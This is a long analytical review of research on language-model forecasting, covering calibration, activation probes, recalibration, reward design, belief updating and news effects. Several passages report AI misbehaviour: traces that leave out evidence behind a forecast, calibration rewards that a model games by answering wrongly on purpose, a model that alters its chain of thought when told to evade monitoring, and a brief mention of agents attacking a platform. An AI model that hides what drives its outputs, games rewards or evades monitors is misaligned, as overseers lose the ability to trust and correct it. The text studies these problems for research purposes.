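The gain of 1.9 points comes from one specialised model, and other comparisons vary widely. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, but asking Llama 3.1 to reason first lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. GPT-5 improved with larger reasoning budgets, but by less each time. On a separate test set, the training method affected accuracy more than whether the model reasoned: a Qwen3 model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 63.4%, and four versions trained to reason scored between 56.5%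 and 67.5%.

Few clean comparisons exist for the newest frontier models. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasting accuracy of 61.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52.1% for Grok 4.7, both at their lowest reasoning setting because their reasoning cannot be turned off. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.3% with reasoning disabled. These are different models, so the differences in accuracy don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

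Chen and colleagues varied reasoning within four open models, but they pooled the results across 87 tasks, of which forecasting is a small part. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. Its average confidence rose much more, from 81.4% to 97.4%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 on a scale from 0 to 2. Chen and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so its rise resembles the sharpening that Sarfati and colleagues found, rather than the stated confidence that hardly moved.

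Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had the worst calibration error of five models, 0.395. The evidence is poor because the model was almost certainly stating confidence in its own answer, although the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". It gave less than 50% on only one of 300 questions, yet its published accuracy scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times. If its figures are treated as confidence in its own answers, its average confidence of 80.1% exceeds its accuracy of 65.3% by about 15 points, which is still overconfident but far less extreme.

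Reasoning seems to matter more when the model has to find its own evidence. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 at five reasoning settings, including none, on 330 questions about events in early 2026. Accuracy increased with effort up to the second-highest setting. But the model also made many more tool calls at the high setting, and in a separate comparison it was twice as accurate when it could search repeatedly as when it had a single query. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better searches rather than better reasoning about the results. Eternis-Forecaster could not gain from better searches because its articles were already in the prompt. An agent forecasting the Calder strike has to think of looking up past votes before the article of 20 February can influence its forecast.

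## Can a model's internal activations show what its written reasoning leaves out?

For every token a language model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The model's output depends on these activations, so whatever determined a forecast must have affected them, even if the trace doesn't mention it. Nobody can read activations directly, but researchers can train a probe to predict something of interest from them. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B to estimate whether its answer will prove correct. They compared these estimates with the model's stated confidence, then used a probe to look for evidence that changed the forecast without changing the trace.

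### How to train a probe

The forecasting model was frozen, so training changed only the probe. Eternis-Forecaster answered each training question once, and another language model marked the answer right or wrong. The probe read the activations from one of the forecasting model's 36 layers and gave a probability p that the answer was right. Its loss was −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the loss for a probability of 0.70 was 0.36 if the answer was right and 1.20 if it was wrong. Suppose the probe can't distinguish between 100 answers, 55 of which are right. Its average loss is lowest if it gives 0.55 for all of them, so this training directly rewards calibration.

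A prompt and its trace contain thousands of tokens, and the probe has to pool their activations into a summary of fixed size. If hₜ is the list of activations at token t and there are T tokens, the usual methods are:

- Mean pooling takes the plain average, (1/T) Σ hₜ.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ aₜhₜ. The weight aₜ is exp(q·hₜ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. The probe learns q, and so learns which tokens deserve more weight.
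- Covariance pooling shrinks each hₜ to a shorter list uₜ (64 numbers in this case), multiplies every pair of numbers in that list, and averages the products over the tokens, (1/T) Σ uₜuₜᵀ. Some versions subtract the averages of the numbers first.

The probe then computes a weighted sum z of the pooled numbers and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Covariance pooling can detect combinations of features that mean pooling misses. If two features are each active on half of the tokens, their averages are 0.5 whether they always occur together or never do, but the average of their product is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. In the experiments, attention probes separated right from wrong answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes separated them about as well and were much better calibrated.

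### Is the probe better calibrated than the model?

Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads to the end of the trace. On 3,020 answers to the 302 OpenForesight test questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence was about right below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers given with 0.93 confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 0.75 confidence only 44%.

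The probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Its calibration score may also be slightly too favorable, because the researchers compared 756 combinations of layer, pooling method and stopping point and seem to have chosen among them using the same test questions.

They also tried questions from Sky Sports and Al Jazeera, which differ from the training questions, and two open models from Zhipu AI that had no special training in forecasting. For those models, they used separate validation questions to choose the probes.

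| Model | Questions | Probe's calibration error | Stated confidence's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | OpenForesight | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | OpenForesight, with more relevant articles | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | OpenForesight, with more relevant articles | 0.102 | 0.255 |

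The probe did better in every row, but its error was more than three times as large on the Al Jazeera questions as on OpenForesight. A probe learns how often answers of a given kind are correct in its training data, and that rate can change with the subject. The stated confidence was also much less informative on the Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC of 0.587.

The probes also had a higher AUROC than the stated number on the GLM models, at 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of this advantage could come from the text, because the traces sometimes contain a draft answer or probability that a probe can pick up. After Sarfati and colleagues removed such runs, the advantage was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111) for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) for GLM-4.5-Air. Only the GLM-4.5-Air result is therefore firm evidence that the activations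 contain information about correctness that the stated number lacks.

Other studies disagree on whether activations are more informative than measures of the model's confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes consistently outperformed stated confidence in three domains. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations from just before Google's Gemma 3 27B answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from a calibrated confidence measure.

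### Would simple recalibration do as well?

The comparison puts the model's stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the probe learned from thousands of outcomes how often answers prove correct, while the stated confidence was not adjusted using any outcomes. Researchers could recalibrate it with a batch of answers whose outcomes are known. For example, if the model is right 70% of the time when it states 0.93, they would replace 0.93 with 0.70 in later answers.

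Platt scaling recalibrates a probability with a smooth curve. It converts the probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. This normally leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls.

Sarfati and colleagues did not report recalibration in their forecasting comparisons. On Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated confidence had almost equal AUROC, so recalibrating the stated confidence could plausibly close the whole gap between them. Isotonic regression would probably suit this model better than Platt scaling. A Platt curve that lowers 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would also lower 0.45 to 0.23, even though the model's confidence was already about right near 0.45.

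They did try recalibration on competition mathematics, with mixed results. For a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to be well calibrated, the calibration error was 0.125 for recalibrated stated confidence and 0.143 for the probe. For the version without that training, it was 0.083 for the probe and 0.270 for the best alternative. The probe had the higher AUROC on both versions.

The closest evidence on forecasts comes from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), which used questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They trained a language model with only a billion parameters to read a question and another model's stated forecast and return a corrected probability, using both outcomes and human forecasts as training data. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from traditional recalibration methods or from models fine-tuned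 for forecasting. A stated forecast can therefore be improved without access to the model's activations, but this doesn't show how well Platt scaling alone would do on Eternis-Forecaster. On another task, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that Platt scaling brought the calibration error of several confidence measures based on the model's output to between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than for recalibrated probes, although a linear probe had the best Brier score.

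The adjustment has to fit the model. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) improved when Platt scaling pushed its forecasts towards 0 or 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a fixed multiplier of √3 from earlier work, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The same multiplier would raise Eternis-Forecaster's 0.75 to 0.87 for answers that are right 44% of the time.

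Recalibration is the obvious first thing to try if someone only wants a better-calibrated final number, since it requires just past forecasts and outcomes. Unlike recalibration, a probe can give an estimate partway through the trace, before the model has stated any number.

### Is the probe a lie detector?

Sarfati and colleagues also use a probe as what they call a lie detector. They applied an attention probe at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.747, to the experiments in which they removed real articles or added false ones. If removing the article on past strike votes cut the Calder forecast from 0.62 to 0.50 while the trace kept the same argument, the probe's estimate might fall from 0.58 to 0.51. That would suggest that something inside the model responded to the missing article.

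Across all 1,792 changes to the evidence, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift, and the probe got the direction right in 83.6% of cases. For the 107 removals that counted as stealth influence, it got the direction right in 78.5%.

Sarfati and colleagues contrast the 0.565 with the correlation of 0.215 between changes in the forecast and changes in the trace. But the 0.215 covers only the 1,303 removals, while the 0.565 also covers 489 false articles, which the model usually adopted and cited openly. The correlation for the trace might also have been higher if those articles had been included. Combining removals with false articles affects the result for direction less, because even if the probe was right about every false article, it must have been right in at least 77% of the removals.

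A more serious problem is that some of the agreement in the 107 cases could be due to chance. The probe's estimate can depend on the trace as well as the prompt, so unusually optimistic traces in the three control runs could raise both the estimate and the stated confidence. Both would then appear to fall together, even if the article had no influence. The probe's average shift in those cases was 0.065. If its estimates are also averages of three runs, a standard deviation of about 0.10 between runs would produce a shift of that size by chance.

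A simple control would be to run an unchanged prompt many times, split the runs into two batches, and measure how often the probe and the stated confidence differ between the batches in the same direction. If that rate were also about 78%, the agreement would provide no information about the articles. Sarfati and colleagues do not appear to report this check.

They compared stealth cases with other cases in which the forecast moved by almost the same amount. The probe's output moved by 0.065 in the stealth cases and 0.088 in the others. They conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. Another explanation is that more of the forecast changes in the stealth cases were noise, in which case we'd expect the activations to respond less.

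Even if the shifts are real, "lie detector" is a poor name for this probe. It estimates whether the answer is correct, not which article influenced it. The experimenter learns that an article mattered by deleting it and seeing the stated probability change, which doesn't require the probe. Someone with only one trace and a probe reading of 0.58 couldn't tell whether the trace had left anything out.

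Leaving something out differs from lying, which usually involves asserting something the speaker believes to be false. A trace that discusses a strike ballot but omits the record of past votes may contain no false statement, and the model may have no internal representation of having relied on that record.

A better probe would be trained to identify which articles influence the forecast. Researchers could remove each article in turn, rerun the model enough times to rule out chance, and label the article by whether removing it changed the forecast. They could then train the probe to predict those labels from the activations of a single run with all the articles included. If the probe worked on new questions, a reader could compare the articles it identifies as influential with those in the trace.

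Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, might do something similar. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) tested four of them on recovering a secret word that a model had been fine-tuned to conceal. The oracles were more accurate when they scored a list of possible words than when they answered freely. For a forecast, the list could be the articles in the prompt.

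### What changing the activations would add

The correlation also doesn't show that the activations the probe reads helped produce the forecast. A layer could contain a signal about the question's difficulty that the probe uses but the model doesn't. To test whether the activations affect the forecast, an experimenter has to change them and see whether the forecast changes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a method that corrupts the input and then restores the original activations at selected layers and positions. For the Calder question, the experimenter would run the model with the article on past votes and save its activations, then run it again with neutral text of the same length in place of the article. Suppose the forecast falls from 0.62 to 0.50. The experimenter then copies the saved activations for the article's tokens at one layer into the second run. If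 the forecast returns to 0.62, those activations carry the article's influence. Copying activations from an unrelated article should not restore the forecast.

The experimenter could also force the model to use exactly the same trace with and without the article. If the final probability still differs, the article affected it by a route other than the words of the trace, and restoring activations could then locate that route. This would be much stronger evidence of hidden influence than a difference in probability between runs with merely similar traces, although the model may rarely write the forced trace without the article.

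Steering is a related method in which the experimenter pushes the activations in a chosen direction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses steering on Gemma 3 27B to argue that internal confidence affects whether the model declines to answer. The low AUROC for correctness in that study shows that a signal can influence what a model does and still be a poor guide to whether the model is right.

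### Can training fix the stated confidence?

Another option is to train the model to state better-calibrated numbers. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. A model that states confidence q therefore gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If its answer has a probability p of being right, stating q = p maximizes its expected reward, which is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately giving a worse answer.

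Without the point for correctness, the model would have an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.21 on average if it tried to answer and reported its confidence honestly, but it could score zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that this happens in practice. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics with only the Brier term, its calibration error was 0.006 and its accuracy was 0.13%.

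*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty can make deliberate errors attractive even when a correct answer earns a point. In the 30% case, an honest attempt would earn an average of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, which is still worse than zero.

These rewards don't guarantee calibration on new subjects. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.42 to 0.16 on trivia questions like those in training. On school mathematics, the error went from 0.32 to 0.33, although AUROC improved. The OpenForesight prompt states that the model will receive the *Beyond Binary Rewards* reward minus 1. Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence still averages about 50%, while about 37% of its answers are right. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve this kind of training by also using the confidence stated during the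 model's reasoning.

None of these rewards depends on why the model chose its number. A model would get the same reward for copying a market price of 70% as for working out 70% from past strike votes. As a remedy, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding traces for being informative about the model's output. In their tests, monitorability improved in three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring. But a trace can predict an output without explaining it. A page of argument about strike votes that always ends in 70% is very informative about the forecast, even if the model copied the 70% from the market.

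Sarfati and colleagues suggest training the model to state the probe's estimate, but they have not tested this. They note that the training might damage the signal the probe reads.

### Models that outsiders can't inspect

Users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can't train probes because they don't have access to the model's activations, and they generally can't read the full reasoning trace either. A forecasting company that uses such a model can test how the model's forecasts respond to evidence, but it can't check whether a summary of the reasoning leaves out part of the trace, or whether the activations contain information missing from both.

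Developers sometimes make exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute evaluated monitorability for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outside researchers also saw traces while investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one investigation, said it would have been much harder without the traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

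Access to traces may also become less valuable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that monitorability, the degree to which someone can identify aspects of a model's behaviour such as harmful intent, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes one set of tests with instructions to alter the written reasoning, which Sol obeyed 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%.

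OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The findings concern behaviour such as sabotage and don't measure how often an ordinary forecast omits an influential article. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI still expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, partly because some improvements let them reason better without writing anything down. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative, but this would help OpenAI far more than its customers.

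Outsiders who can't see a closed model's activations can use an open model as a stand-in. *Pinocchio* (2026) includes a baseline that generates five answers to a question with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and counts how many agree with the closed model's answer. The count can flag a doubtful forecast, but it can't show which article the closed model relied on. An outsider still has to remove articles and rerun the question to find that out.

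## Do models weigh news as a rational forecaster would?

A series of a model's stated probabilities can expose faulty reasoning before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a Calder strike at 70%, and a mediator will report tomorrow. She thinks a good report and a bad one are equally likely, and she would forecast 50% after a good report and 90% after a bad one. She knows her forecast will move by 20 points but not in which direction, and the two possible forecasts average 70%, the same as today's. If they averaged 75%, she would have a reason to forecast 75% today.

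This is the martingale property. If Δb is the change from a prior belief to the next one, a rational forecaster's average change is zero whatever her prior belief p:

E[Δb | prior = p] = 0

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test that doesn't require knowing how events turned out. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit the line Δb = β₀ + β₁ × prior, where the prior is the earlier belief and Δb is the change from it. The slope β₁, the Martingale Score, equals the covariance between the prior and the change divided by the variance of the priors. If the average change is zero at every prior, the slope is therefore zero apart from sampling error. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

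With a slope of 0.04, the expected updates from priors of 0.8 and 0.3 differ by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. If the intercept β₀ is −0.02, the belief of 0.8 rises by 0.012 on average and the belief of 0.3 falls by 0.008. The slope applies to each step of reasoning, so after ten steps the two beliefs would average about 0.94 and 0.20.

A score of zero doesn't guarantee rational updating. If a forecaster raises every belief by five points whenever she reads the news, her updates are completely predictable, but she still scores zero because the regression's intercept captures the constant shift and the slope is zero.

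### Beliefs that grow while the model reasons

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, value-laden questions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a conference would accept a paper. They reasoned step by step with no system prompt, with a prompt to think critically, or with a prompt to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

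The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. All three exceptions were paper reviews with the one-sided prompt. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for value-laden questions. The forecasting average falls to 0.025 without the six settings in which the model had instructions to argue one side, though nine of the remaining 12 scores were significantly above zero. When two copies of a model debated each forecasting question instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

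Settings with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The association held when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. Comparing settings can't establish the causal effect on accuracy that they describe, because a weaker model may both entrench its beliefs more and forecast worse.

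Entrenchment can arise because a model's first forecast is irrationally cautious, even if its later reasoning is sound. Suppose a model starts at 60% on questions where the event happens 80% of the time, and at 40% where it happens 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these forecasts to 80% and 20%, the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but the Martingale Score is 2, fifty times the slope in the earlier example. Higher Martingale Scores are linked to worse Brier scores, which suggests that this harmless sharpening isn't the main explanation for entrenchment. Some may still occur, because He and colleagues also found that updates moved slightly towards the truth on average.

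The judge is a bigger concern. Its prompt tells it to give its own belief "as an independent third-party observer", so the score measures how GPT-4o responds to the text, which may differ from what the forecasting model would have said at that point. The judge also sees the entire trace and estimates all the beliefs at once. If the later steps influence its estimate of the starting belief, a perfectly rational reasoner will appear entrenched. Suppose starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and updates have one of 0.10. If the judge's starting estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the next belief, a perfectly rational reasoner will score about 0.014, over half of the 0.025 average. Random errors in the starting estimate lower the score, because an estimate that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a lower one.

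Two human evaluators' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. But each evaluator rated only about 20 problems and did the task the same way as GPT-4o, so their agreement with it doesn't rule out this bias. Asking the model for a probability after each step, before it writes the next one, would avoid the bias.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason at length, entrenched significantly less than the others. Today's leading models are also trained to reason at length, so the averages may overstate how much they entrench. The forecasting test also gave the models no news, so it measures how a model's beliefs drift as it reasons, which may not predict how they change when it reads something new.

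### One headline compared with the human crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test of how models respond to news. It matches 203 yes/no questions from Metaculus with news items, making 1,613 pairs. The model forecasts first as of the day the question opened, then as of a later date, with the title and headline of one article from that date in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period, which they treat as a stand-in for rational updating.

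Yuan and colleagues tested three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and three counterparts without that training. The reasoning models matched the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in 25% to 35% of cases, and the others did so in 22% to 26%. The typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was about 0.15 to 0.16. When the 8B reasoning model was asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, its agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to almost 49%, so it often identified the direction of the evidence without changing its probability to match.

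Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too conservatively. The two larger reasoning models' tendency to choose "still" when asked for a direction supports this. But the comparison with the crowd is unfair when a model sees only one headline, because the crowd's change reflects everything that has happened since the question opened. If the crowd on the Calder question moved from 40% to 70% after a ballot, a failed offer and a walkout at another port, a model that was shown only the walkout story and moved from 40% to 48% might have weighed it correctly.

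When a second condition gave the models every headline collected since the opening date, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7B model and from 34% to 30% for the 8B model, and barely changed for the smallest. The added headlines should have reduced the gap, so these models seem unable to combine a series of reports, which is a more serious problem than caution about a single one.

The measurements also make it hard to tell whether a model changed its forecast too little. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a shift of three percentage points. The crowd's forecasts were converted with a formula that turns 75% into 0.64 and 95% into 0.72, so a model that matched the crowd's 20-point rise would seem to have changed its forecast too much. The formula uses the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, whereas the model's belief is its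 probability of "yes". If the analysis followed those definitions literally, the two numbers would move in opposite directions on questions that resolved "no", even when the model and the crowd agreed, and the reported agreement rates would be too low.

### Rumours, recent headlines and the wrong MATS

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used larger models and more news per question. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same 150 questions twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. Each of the six categories had 25 questions, so the four models together gave 100 answers per category each time. The table shows how many were correct, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

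| Category | Correct without news, of 100 | Correct with news, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| All categories, of 600 | 382 | 373 |

News made almost no difference overall. Only GPT-5 improved, from 94 to 99 correct answers out of 150. Each category had only 25 questions, so a few questions that misled several models at once could account for the seemingly large changes within categories.

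Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and illustrate each with a single question:

- Rumour overweighting: asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model answered "no" with confidence 0.85. After reading headlines that a rise to 150% was "likely", it answered "yes" with confidence 0.65.
- Definition drift: asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and said "yes". Search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show then led it to reinterpret the name and say "no".
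- Recency bias: asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model changed from "no" (0.34) to "yes" (0.54) after reading about record highs and an index close to 6,000.

The examples show what can go wrong, but without a count of how often each mistake occurred, they don't show which problem matters most. In the trucking show example, the model was weighing evidence about a different event, so its mistake wasn't really an error of weighing.

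On the S&P question, a rational forecaster would have given the index about a 36% chance of finishing above 6,050 if it stood at 6,000 with five trading days left and typically moved 1% a day in either direction. This is close to the model's original 0.34, assuming that number was its probability of "yes". The headlines might have justified a small change, but not a move to 54%. The index finished lower, but this adds little to the argument.

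The study's Brier scores are unreliable because it isn't always clear what the confidence numbers refer to. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its reported Brier score was 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34, which would require 50% confidence in every right answer and complete certainty in every wrong one. Some of the model's confidence in "no" was probably scored as a probability of "yes", as seems to have happened in Nel's study of calibration.

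### More articles, higher forecasts

Lu compared forecasts with and without retrieved news on 500 ForecastBench questions, before adding any fabricated articles. Only 15% of the events happened. Without news, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts averaged 33%, with a Brier score of 0.159. With up to ten relevant articles per question, the average rose to 49% and the Brier score worsened to 0.250. The model treated coverage of a possible event as a reason to expect it. The articles did contain useful information, though, because the model became slightly better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't (AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.722).

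A stricter filter and a prompt that stressed base rates lowered the average forecast to 39% and improved the Brier score to 0.184. That was still worse than using no news, and always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.127.

The average forecast also rose with the number of articles the system kept, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Part of this could be rational, since newspapers may write more about events that are likely to happen. But Lu's five neutral placebo articles also raised the average forecast, by 0.03 to 0.07 depending on the system. Lu's printed example of a neutral article, for a question on whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, mentions subpoenas and a failure to meet reserve requirements. Anyone who believed it would have good reason to raise their forecast, so the rise from neutral articles isn't purely a bias towards "yes".

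Repeated coverage is another problem because several reports may contain only one piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a strike at 50%, then reads that Calder's mediator has resigned, which is twice as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. Her odds go from 1 to 2, and her forecast rises to 67%. Her forecast should stay there if four more newspapers repeat the story. If she treats all five reports as independent, her odds become 2⁵ = 32 and her forecast 97%.

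Lu tried making one forecast from each article and one from no article, then taking the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. The median prevents five copies of a story from counting five times, but it also fails to combine the evidence from five independent facts. If each fact on its own justified 67%, the median would stay near 67% even if the five together justified 97%. The improvement suggests that, for this model, being swayed by the amount of coverage hurt accuracy more than failing to combine evidence did.

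### Overreacting and underreacting

Fabricated articles shift these models' forecasts sharply, yet EvolveCast finds that the models update too little. The results are compatible because the experiments used very different news. Lu's false article on Tether said the company had filed for bankruptcy, which nearly answers the question. An EvolveCast item is a real headline that may bear on the question only indirectly, so the model has to work out how much more likely the headline would be if the event were going to happen. Small models may update strongly on a text that states a conclusion but too little on one that requires an inference.

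A large change in a forecast can be rational. A forecaster who believes a report that Tether has filed for bankruptcy should move close to certainty. Ignoring the publisher's name, as Lu's model did, is the clearer mistake, since a rational forecaster would discount a claim from an obscure website. The move on the tariff question was too large because the headlines reported a possibility, while the question required a policy in force by the deadline.

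The order of the evidence may also matter. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game with a known Bayesian answer. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before naming the biased one. The researchers fitted a model of memory to each player. In this model, a "forgetful" player gives the latest observation full weight and earlier ones progressively less, and a "stubborn" player does the reverse. If the weight falls by about 40% with each step back, a forgetful player gives the first of six observations only 8% of the weight of the last. A forgetful forecaster would overreact to the latest article and underreact to earlier ones.

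It is unclear which pattern applies to news. Karkar and Chopra think models give too much weight to recent headlines, while Yuan and colleagues suggest that their models often overemphasised earlier ones. Neither study changed the order of the articles. Presenting the same six articles in several random orders would show whether position matters. A rational forecaster who can see the dates should reach the same probability whatever the order.

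In the button game, extended reasoning mainly helped models use the evidence they had. It reduced the loss in success rate from poor final inferences by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. The forecasting agents in *FutureSim* seemed to benefit more from better searches, perhaps because choosing a real-world search query is much harder than choosing among four buttons.

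### Writing down the belief at every step

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, combines evidence from its searches using the written record it updates at every step. The record also includes a confidence level and the model's reason for each change of belief. Murphy acknowledges that the name uses "Bayesian" loosely, because the model produces each new probability directly instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

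Murphy tested the record by comparing the agent with a version that had the same searches and full history but no structured belief. The comparison covered 400 ForecastBench questions and used the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

| Model | Gain on market questions | Overall gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.34 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.06 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
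| GPT-5.4 | −0.62 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on market questions corresponds to its Brier score improving from about 0.045 to 0.025. Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 didn't benefit. He suggests that the record may have made the Gemini models more stable or helped them write better search queries.

Another possible explanation is that the record kept each run close to the market price. Both versions of the agent could see the price, and copying it would have scored 81.5 on these questions. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9, so its own research made its forecasts worse than the price. With the record, it scored 84.2, and the standard deviation between its five runs on a market question fell from 0.094 to 0.030. Staying close to the price would often be rational, because traders have usually read the same news, so an agent that adjusts the price for a public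 report counts the report twice.

Murphy also tried calculating the update explicitly. A model rates from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. Each result then changes the log-odds by α ln((r₁ + 0.5)/(r₀ + 0.5)), where r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings and an α below 1 reduces the weight of all the evidence. Suppose a report gets 8 if a Calder strike is coming and 4 if it isn't. A forecast of 50% would rise to 65% with α = 1, but only to 56% with α = 0.35, the value that worked best for the most accurate variant. That value removes about two-thirds of the ratings' weight, as we'd expect if successive search results overlapped. On 80 questions, this variant scored 65.7, which was better than ignoring the evidence (63.1) but worse than the written record (70.4), even though Murphy chose α on the same questions. Cao and colleagues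 had more success with a similar calculation.

In one of the printed runs, the agent's written belief lagged behind the evidence. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent raised its probability to 65% after reading about the executive order renaming the gulf, and kept it there through six inconclusive searches. A rational forecaster would have lowered it. If each search had a 30% chance of finding confirmation when the answer was yes, and none when it was no, one failed search would lower the probability from 65% to 57%, and six independent failures would lower it to 18%. Similar searches tend to fail together, so the right figure was probably higher than 18%.

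At the final step, the agent lowered its forecast to 28% on the grounds that the site used static maps, which take years to update. The correct answer was no. Murphy attributes the drop to concerns the agent already had but combined only when it committed to an answer. If so, the 65% it had written earlier left out evidence that later determined its forecast. However, the agent wrote that 65% before it saw the results of its last search, which included information about the static maps, so the drop could also be a normal response to new evidence.

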